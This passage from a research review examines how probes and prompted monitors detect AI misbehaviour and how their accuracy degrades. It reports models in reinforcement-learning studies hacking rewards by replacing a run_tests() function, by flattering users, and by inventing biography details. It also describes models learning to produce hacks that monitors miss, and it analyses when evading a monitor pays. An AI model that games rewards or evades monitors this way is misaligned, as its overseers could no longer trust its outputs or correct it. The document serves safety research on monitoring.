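Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on the few spam emails they had. This directly tests adding staged cases to natural ones, because the original spam and the test spam were both real. Doubling the number of cases this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real ones. Multiplying the number of cases by ten or twenty made the probes worse, especially when there were very few originals. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style, and they found that some of its emails were nearly identical. They also note that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so the same amounts may not work for subtler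 misbehaviour.

Using more varied staged cases doesn't reliably close the gap either. Combining more types of lie did not close it for Hopkins and colleagues' detectors.

### Finding misbehaviour in a long record

Staged records are often much shorter than those a detector will be used on. Storf and colleagues' single-model transcripts, for example, were far shorter than the research runs in HackBench. A detector can fail on long records even if it reliably detects the same misbehaviour in short ones.

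In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran into this problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes detect misbehaviour by users rather than by the model, but they work in the same way as the probes described earlier. The training prompts were short, while the tests included prompts of around 900,000 tokens, conversations that turned malicious over several messages, and attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories.

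The simplest probe scores each token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σ w · hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the list of activations at token j, w is the list of fitted weights, and n is the number of tokens. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it gets only 1/9,000 of the weight in the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh a few harmful ones.

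Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe takes the highest token score from each of several scoring functions and adds these scores together. This stops innocent text from diluting the signal, but a long prompt has many more innocent tokens that could score highly. The version they selected for further tests averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd token has less effect.

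| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
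| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The window probe missed only 3% of the long attacks, although it had never been trained on long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much. Neither change helped much with the rewritten attacks, and the window probe still missed 42.5% of them. A better architecture can fix a problem caused by length without helping the detector recognise unfamiliar wording.

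The false-alarm rates on short prompts are the most realistic figures in the table because those prompts included real user traffic. Experts curated the short attacks, and models helped produce the multi-turn and rewritten ones, so the miss rates may differ for real attacks.

#### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed every language model they tested, but their results don't support this. They combined the error rates into a weighted score in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. On that score, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04%, lower than any probe's. When they cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth of its original value, the window probe had a lower error than Flash, 0.88% against 1.32%.

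The probe's larger advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, Flash. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two, using two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and passes the rest to Flash. At the best setting, Flash read about 8% of the prompts, and the combination had a lower error than either detector alone. However, the error bars were wide, and Kramár and colleagues chose this setting by comparing results on the test data.

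This arrangement helps only if the probe is uncertain about the cases it would otherwise miss. If a natural case differs so much from the staged ones that the probe gives it a very low score, it never reaches the language model.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, a 2026 paper, tests a different change to the probe, in which it compares each record with a fixed set of reference examples. These probes had an AUROC of 0.753 when the data changed from one set of mathematics problems to another, compared with 0.630 for standard probes. But they did only about as well as standard probes when moved between collections of harmful conversations (0.779 against 0.783).

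### Setting the threshold on natural records

The false positive rate depends only on innocent records, so a developer can set the threshold without any natural cases. The developer scores a sample of innocent records from ordinary use and sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed. With 1,000 records, the true false positive rate will probably be within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%. If the sample contains undiscovered misbehaviour with high scores, the threshold will be too high and the detector will miss more cases.

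This kind of recalibration can't restore a ranking that the detector has lost. Suppose a detector gives scores from 0 upwards, and its developer used staged data to set the threshold at 6. The table shows two ways natural records might differ from the staged ones (the figures are invented).

| Records | Innocent records above 6 | Cases above 6 | Innocent records above 8 | Cases above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
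| Staged | 5% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Natural, with every score 2 points higher | 20% | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| Natural, with the ranking mostly lost | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |

In both natural collections, the old threshold of 6 flags 20% of the innocent records, and raising it to 8 brings the false positive rate back to 5%. At the new threshold, recall in the first collection is 90%, the same as on staged data, because the records kept their order by score. In the second, recall is only 10%. Lowering the threshold back to 6 would raise recall to just 30% and produce four times as many false alarms.

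A developer who looks only at innocent records can't tell these two situations apart. The Apollo probe had both problems to some extent on trained lies.

Some methods adjust the threshold automatically as the records change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests weighted conformal prediction. Conformal prediction lets a classifier answer with more than one possible label and sets its threshold so that the answer includes the right label at a target rate, such as 90% of the time. The weighted version gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new records. It recovered up to 39 percentage points of lost accuracy for one classifier. For the others, the method of estimating the weights failed until the researchers simplified the inputs. The weighting also assumes that a given record would still get the same label, which a change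 from staged to natural cases doesn't guarantee.

The same researchers built an alarm for changes in incoming records. It detected 86.8% of the changes in their main experiment but missed 38 of 40 when the new records were attacks that had already fooled the classifier. Such an alarm could also miss natural cases that a detector mistakes for innocent records.

### Keeping natural cases for the final test

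Only labelled natural cases can show whether any of these changes has improved recall on natural misbehaviour. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes scanners built to find violations in AI agents' transcripts. The ordinary transcripts contained few clear violations, so the researchers altered tasks and prompts to stage more. They used the staged violations only to develop the scanners and left them out of the final test.

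Each natural case used for training leaves one fewer for testing. With 40 natural test cases, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and with 20 it is about 18 points. Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that even a handful of natural cases can help with training, so a developer with 50 might train on ten and keep 40 for testing. Cases from the same task should all go in either the training set or the test set, or the detector may score well by recognising the task rather than the misbehaviour.

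The developer also has to make every choice before looking at the test results. Someone who tries 20 prompts, probes or thresholds on the same 40 cases and reports the best score will overestimate the detector's performance, as Natarajan and colleagues probably did when they chose the best performer separately for each collection.

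## Monitors for reward hacking during reinforcement learning

A test set of natural cases measures how well a detector finds misbehaviour that has already happened. During reinforcement learning, however, the monitored model changes after every batch of answers, and a monitor that affects the reward also affects how the model changes. Recall measured before training can therefore be badly out of date a few hundred steps later.

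### How a monitor enters the training loop

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. One training step with a monitor works like this:

1. The algorithm picks 16 problems and the model writes 16 answers to each, 256 in all.
2. The task's own scoring program gives every answer a reward.
3. The monitor scores every answer and flags those above its threshold.
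4. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the rewards of flagged answers, or drops those answers from the step.
5. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same problem, then adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Each coding run had 400 steps, so the model wrote about 102,000 answers.

The usual penalty in the coding task was 3.0, the same as the reward for passing the tests. Suppose 15 of the 16 answers to a hard problem are honest but wrong, earning 0.5 each because the code compiles, and the other is a hack that earns 3.5. If the monitor misses the hack, the hack's reward is far above the average of about 0.7, and the model becomes more likely to hack. If the monitor flags the hack, its reward falls to 0.5, the same as the other answers, so this group doesn't make the model more or less likely to hack.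 A false alarm on an honest failure is harsher, because it lowers the reward to −2.5.

A monitor that only reports leaves out step 4, so its flags don't change the reward. Developers can still read the flags and stop the run or repair the task.

The data shift at every step in both arrangements, because each update changes which answers the model writes next. Even a monitor that only reports has to cope with hacks becoming more common and with new kinds of hack. If the monitor changes the reward, training also favours the hacks it misses. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of hacks are of a kind the monitor catches 95% of the time, and 10% are of a kind it catches 20% of the time. Its recall is

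0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5%

Suppose 90% of a model's reward hacks are of a common kind that the monitor catches 95% of the time, and 10% are of a rare kind that it catches 20% of the time. The monitor then misses common hacks amounting to 4.5% of the total and rare ones amounting to 8%. If the model's next hacks follow the same proportions as the missed ones, 64% are of the kind that was rare, and recall drops from 87.5% to 47%. Another round lowers recall to about 23%, although the monitor still catches each kind as often as it did at the start. Real training updates are much smaller, so the same change would take many steps.

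### Three tasks that invite hacking

Besides the coding task, in which the model can replace the `run_tests()` function, Wong and colleagues built two others. In the medical task, a patient's question ends with a suggested answer, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer, but a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. The model hacks this reward through sycophancy, even though correct answers would earn more.

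In the biography task, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. Its reward depends on the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, the quality of the writing and the number of claims, which counts double. Without a monitor, the model learned to invent details. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of supported claims fell from 23% to 11%.

As in the coding task, nobody told the model to hack. The researchers ran each set-up ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems.

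The researchers tried two basic monitors. One was an activation probe trained on data from outside the task, based on the design that Google DeepMind tested on Gemini. The other was a prompted monitor, Qwen3-235B, whose instructions described reward hacking in general without mentioning the loophole. For comparison, the researchers trained probes on hacks from earlier runs of the same task.

| Task | Outside training data | AUROC, outside data | AUROC, hacks from the same task |
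|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Lies, sycophancy and sandbagging | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Medical | Sycophancy produced by system prompts | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Biography | Labelled hallucinations | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The medical result comes closest to the comparison between staged and natural cases that the lie detector studies lack. Both probes were trained to detect sycophancy in the same task, one on staged examples and the other on natural ones. The difference of 0.26 may overstate the effect of staging, because the staged examples also covered other subjects. The probe trained on natural hacks also had an advantage because its training and test examples came from the same three runs.

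The threshold was also less accurate on a new task. It was meant to flag 5% of innocent answers, but in the coding task the coding probe flagged 9.6% of them and caught only 51% of the hacks.

Most coding runs with either basic monitor still ended in hacking. A run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if correct answers fell below half the starting rate. The models had learned to give answers that the monitors missed. They also finished training solving far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole. Performance finished slightly above its starting level with the prompted monitor and slightly below it with the probe.

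### Random errors and systematic errors

To test how much accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the correct label for every answer and reversing it at random, often enough to give an accuracy of 90%, 70% or 50%. The 70% and 90% versions matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at preserving performance. The 70% result is more informative because both real monitors were more accurate than that in tests before training, with the probe at 76% and the prompted monitor at 86%.

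If a monitor's errors are random, every hack has the same chance of being missed. Training then can't favour one kind of hack for escaping detection more often, so recall stays the same throughout training. A real monitor's errors follow patterns, as in the example with two kinds of hack, and its accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show how quickly training will move the model towards answers the monitor misclassifies.

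### When hacking pays

Wong and colleagues compare the average reward for hacking with that for an honest attempt. Let r be the monitor's recall, f its false positive rate, and s the share of problems that the model can solve. If the code always compiles and an unflagged hack always succeeds, the average rewards are

hack = 3.5 − 3r

attempt = 0.5 + 3s − 3f

At the point where hacking usually took off, the model solved about 35% of the problems. Under a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, r is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt 1.25. Hacking pays again when

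r − f < 1 − s

With f at 10% and s at 35%, this means a recall below 75%.

The researchers say the false alarms affect 10% of correct attempts, but their figure of 1.25 follows only if the monitor penalises 10% of all attempts. If false alarms affected only correct attempts, an attempt would earn about 1.45, and hacking would again earn more than that if recall fell below about 69%.

The same formulas give the average rewards under the real monitors, using the error rates measured before training.

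| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Reward for a hack | Reward for an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on outside data | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

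With the probe as the monitor, hacking earned much more reward than honesty even before the model had adapted to it. This explains part of the probe's failure, since it never caught enough hacks to make honesty the better-rewarded choice. With Qwen3-235B as the monitor, hacking earned slightly more than honesty at the start, and any loss of recall would have widened the gap.

But this calculation doesn't fully explain the results. It strongly favours hacking under the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy, yet that monitor did at least as well as the real ones. It also gives almost the same figures for Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1, but models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained against Qwen3-235B solved only 12.7%. More capable monitors tended to lose less accuracy during training, and starting error rates don't reflect that loss.

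The average also hides differences between problems. If the model never solves a problem, s is zero for that problem, and hacking has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the monitor's recall is below 100%. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so it keeps reinforcing hacks on hard problems even when honest attempts earn more reward on average across problems.

Easier problems reduced hacking. The model initially solved 20% of the standard problems and 49% of an easier set. Without a monitor, it ended up hacking in every run on the standard set but in only 60% of runs on the easier set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easier runs hardly changed the result, so stopping too early doesn't explain the lower rate.

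### Training the probe on hacks from the same task

A developer who has already seen a model hack can train a probe on those hacks and restart training. Wong and colleagues trained a coding probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs using the probe to supply the penalty. None of the repeated runs ended in hacking. The probe also suppressed hacking in runs with seven new seeds.

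The probe itself was unreliable on the new seeds, even though they change little more than the order of the problems. Drift is the change in the probe's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the same answers are run through the trained model instead of the original one. Average drift was zero on the old seeds and −0.32 on the new ones (95% interval −0.36 to −0.27), about as bad as the −0.24 for the probe trained on outside data.

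These runs used medium-difficulty problems, some of which had also been used to train the probe. Both the difficulty level and the overlap probably helped the probe. The method is also expensive, because the developer has to let some runs go wrong and then repeat them.

A monitor can get worse even if the model never hacks. In one run, the researchers gave the probe trained on outside data a low threshold, and it flagged about 60% of answers at first and almost none by the end. The model never learned to hack, so every flag was a false alarm. Over the same run, the probe's recall on stored hacks from other runs dropped from 89% to 48%. If the model had started to hack later, the probe would probably have missed about half of the hacks. To a developer watching only the flags, this would look like a clean run in which the monitor was becoming more accurate.

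Adding a second monitor may not solve the problem. In the first three runs that used Qwen3-235B as the monitor for the penalty, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other language models that had played no part in training fell by 30% to 34% on answers from the same runs. Two prompted monitors can therefore miss the same hacks, which would make a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of hacks too low.

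### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Weak penalties and high thresholds failed to prevent hacking in the coding task. Stronger penalties prevented more of it but tended to cause more drift when the monitor was a probe. The strongest version doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score. In 40% of runs with this version, the model almost stopped producing correct answers.

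Dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them avoided drift in the probes, though some runs still ended in hacking. With prompted monitors, dropping and penalising gave the same result. Dropping can fail even when the labels are perfect. Wong and colleagues removed every answer that met their definition of a hack, and four of ten runs still ended in hacking. Their definition required both a replaced test function and a wrong solution, so answers that replaced the function but solved the problem stayed in and earned full reward. The model therefore still learned to replace the function.

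In the medical and biography tasks, the researchers combined a lower threshold with easier replacements for some hard problems. They also used a more capable prompted monitor or, with probes, dropped the flagged answers. The table shows how much the improved monitors changed the hacking rate on test questions compared with no monitor.

| Task | Improved probe | Improved prompted monitor |
|---|---|---|
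| Medical | −22 points | −23 points |
| Biography | −9 points | −86 points |

Both monitors reduced sycophancy in the medical task to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe needed a very low threshold to do this. It caught 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of the answers that weren't hacks, which would make it useless for choosing transcripts for people to read. False alarms matter less when the algorithm can drop the flagged answer and continue with the rest.

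The biography probe barely helped because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared as hacking became established, despite a measured recall of 68%. The prompted monitor nearly eliminated hacking in the same task but didn't fully restore accuracy. Wikipedia supported 32% of the claims made by the model trained with this monitor, compared with 49% for a model trained without the loophole.

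All these results come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers already knew about. A larger model might find hacks that nobody had thought to define.

### Different models leave different hacks

Hacks can become harder to catch even if the monitor has no effect on training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied character training, which teaches a model to follow a written set of principles. They trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on principles that included never gaming an evaluation, then applied reinforcement learning in programming tasks that rewarded hacking.

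The character training didn't prevent hacking. On ImpossibleBench's short programming problems, the ordinary model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. Two character-trained versions reached 52% and 13%.

After training, Khursheed and colleagues had three Claude models score transcripts of the hacks, with thresholds set to flag 2% of innocent runs. On the short problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86% of the ordinary model's hacks but only 61% of the character-trained models' when it couldn't read their reasoning. The two stronger monitors caught most hacks from both groups. The exact percentages depend on thresholds set using only 187 innocent runs, so fewer than four false alarms determined each threshold.

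On ImpossibleBench's larger software projects, all three monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks than of the other models' hacks. On the 70 tasks that every model had hacked, however, the monitors caught hacks from both groups about equally often. Most of the difference on these projects therefore came from which tasks each model hacked on. The researchers didn't repeat this check on the short problems, so the choice of tasks may not explain the difference between 61% and 86%.

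A monitor's recall can change with the mix of tasks on which a model hacks. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks on easy tasks and 50% on difficult ones. Its recall is 82% for a model that commits 80% of its hacks on easy tasks, but 66% for a model that commits 40% of its hacks on them. A monitor tested on one model's hacks can therefore have lower recall when developers use it on another model, even if both models hack in the same way.

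### Predicting when hacking will take over

Monitors become less reliable as training continues, so it would help to know how long a run can last before hacking takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict this without carrying out the run. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks, so onset comes well after the first hack.

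The study covered 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models, most of them on a coding task with the same `run_tests()` loophole. The runs varied in model size, problem order, number of answers per problem and learning rate. A higher hacking rate before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset of reward hacking.

SimHack doesn't simulate the language model itself. For each problem, it keeps track of three probabilities: that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. At each simulated step, it draws answers from those probabilities and updates them:

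new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

The terms α and β depend on the answers just drawn. They represent the effects of rewarding those answers, which strengthens existing habits and spreads behaviour from one problem to others. The actual program applies the update to log-odds and smooths it over time. SimHack estimates these effects from a few real runs, then simulates a new training plan many times to get a range of onset steps.

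After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, SimHack predicted when reward hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans. Its predicted median was off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the plans had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. An estimate based on five real runs of each plan was off by 23.5%, with a correlation of 0.67. Both methods had zero error for one plan, probably because reward hacking never began in those runs and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without that plan, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

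Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose four orders for presenting the problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. Starting with the easiest problems led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. Easier problems had helped in the experiments with monitors, but there they replaced hard problems, whereas an easy-first order only postpones the hard ones. The researchers suggest that when the hard problems arrive, correct answers become too rare to compete with hacks.

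SimHack learned from labels based on the tests and fixed rules, which are far more reliable than a typical monitor. With a monitor's flags as labels, it would predict when the flags become common, which may be much later than when hacks do. If H is the share of answers that are hacks, the flagged share is

r · H + f · (1 − H)

The coding probe trained on outside data has a recall of 51% and a false positive rate of 9.6%, so it would flag half of all responses only when H, the share that hack, is about 98%. If recall fell further during training, the probe might never flag half.

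### Developers' review of training transcripts

AI developers also search training transcripts for hacks so that they can repair the tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with tools that repeatedly summarise them. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

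That number is less impressive given the size of training runs, since even 300,000 transcripts would be only about as many as the answers from three of the small coding runs with Qwen3-4B. It also doesn't show what share of the hacks the review found. If a review of 300,000 randomly chosen transcripts found no hacks of a certain kind, then by the rule of three, that kind would probably occur less than once in 100,000 transcripts, provided that the summaries mention every such hack. The limit rises to one in 50,000 if the summaries mention only half of them, and the review sets no limit if they describe the hack as ordinary work.

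Finding hacks is useful only if developers can act on them. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic post as reporting that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them.

Developers can catch more reward hacking by reading the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers in which this caught far more reward hacking in programming tasks than reading actions alone. They also describe keeping the reasoning out of the reward as recommended practice, so the monitor that reads the reasoning only reports what it finds and does not affect the reward.

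*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that monitors that read a model's reasoning can't find reasoning the model never writes down. It adds that most of Anthropic's evaluators came from the same family of models as the one under evaluation, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Using models from other companies might not fully fix this, because the four prompted monitors that lost accuracy together in the coding task came from four different developers.
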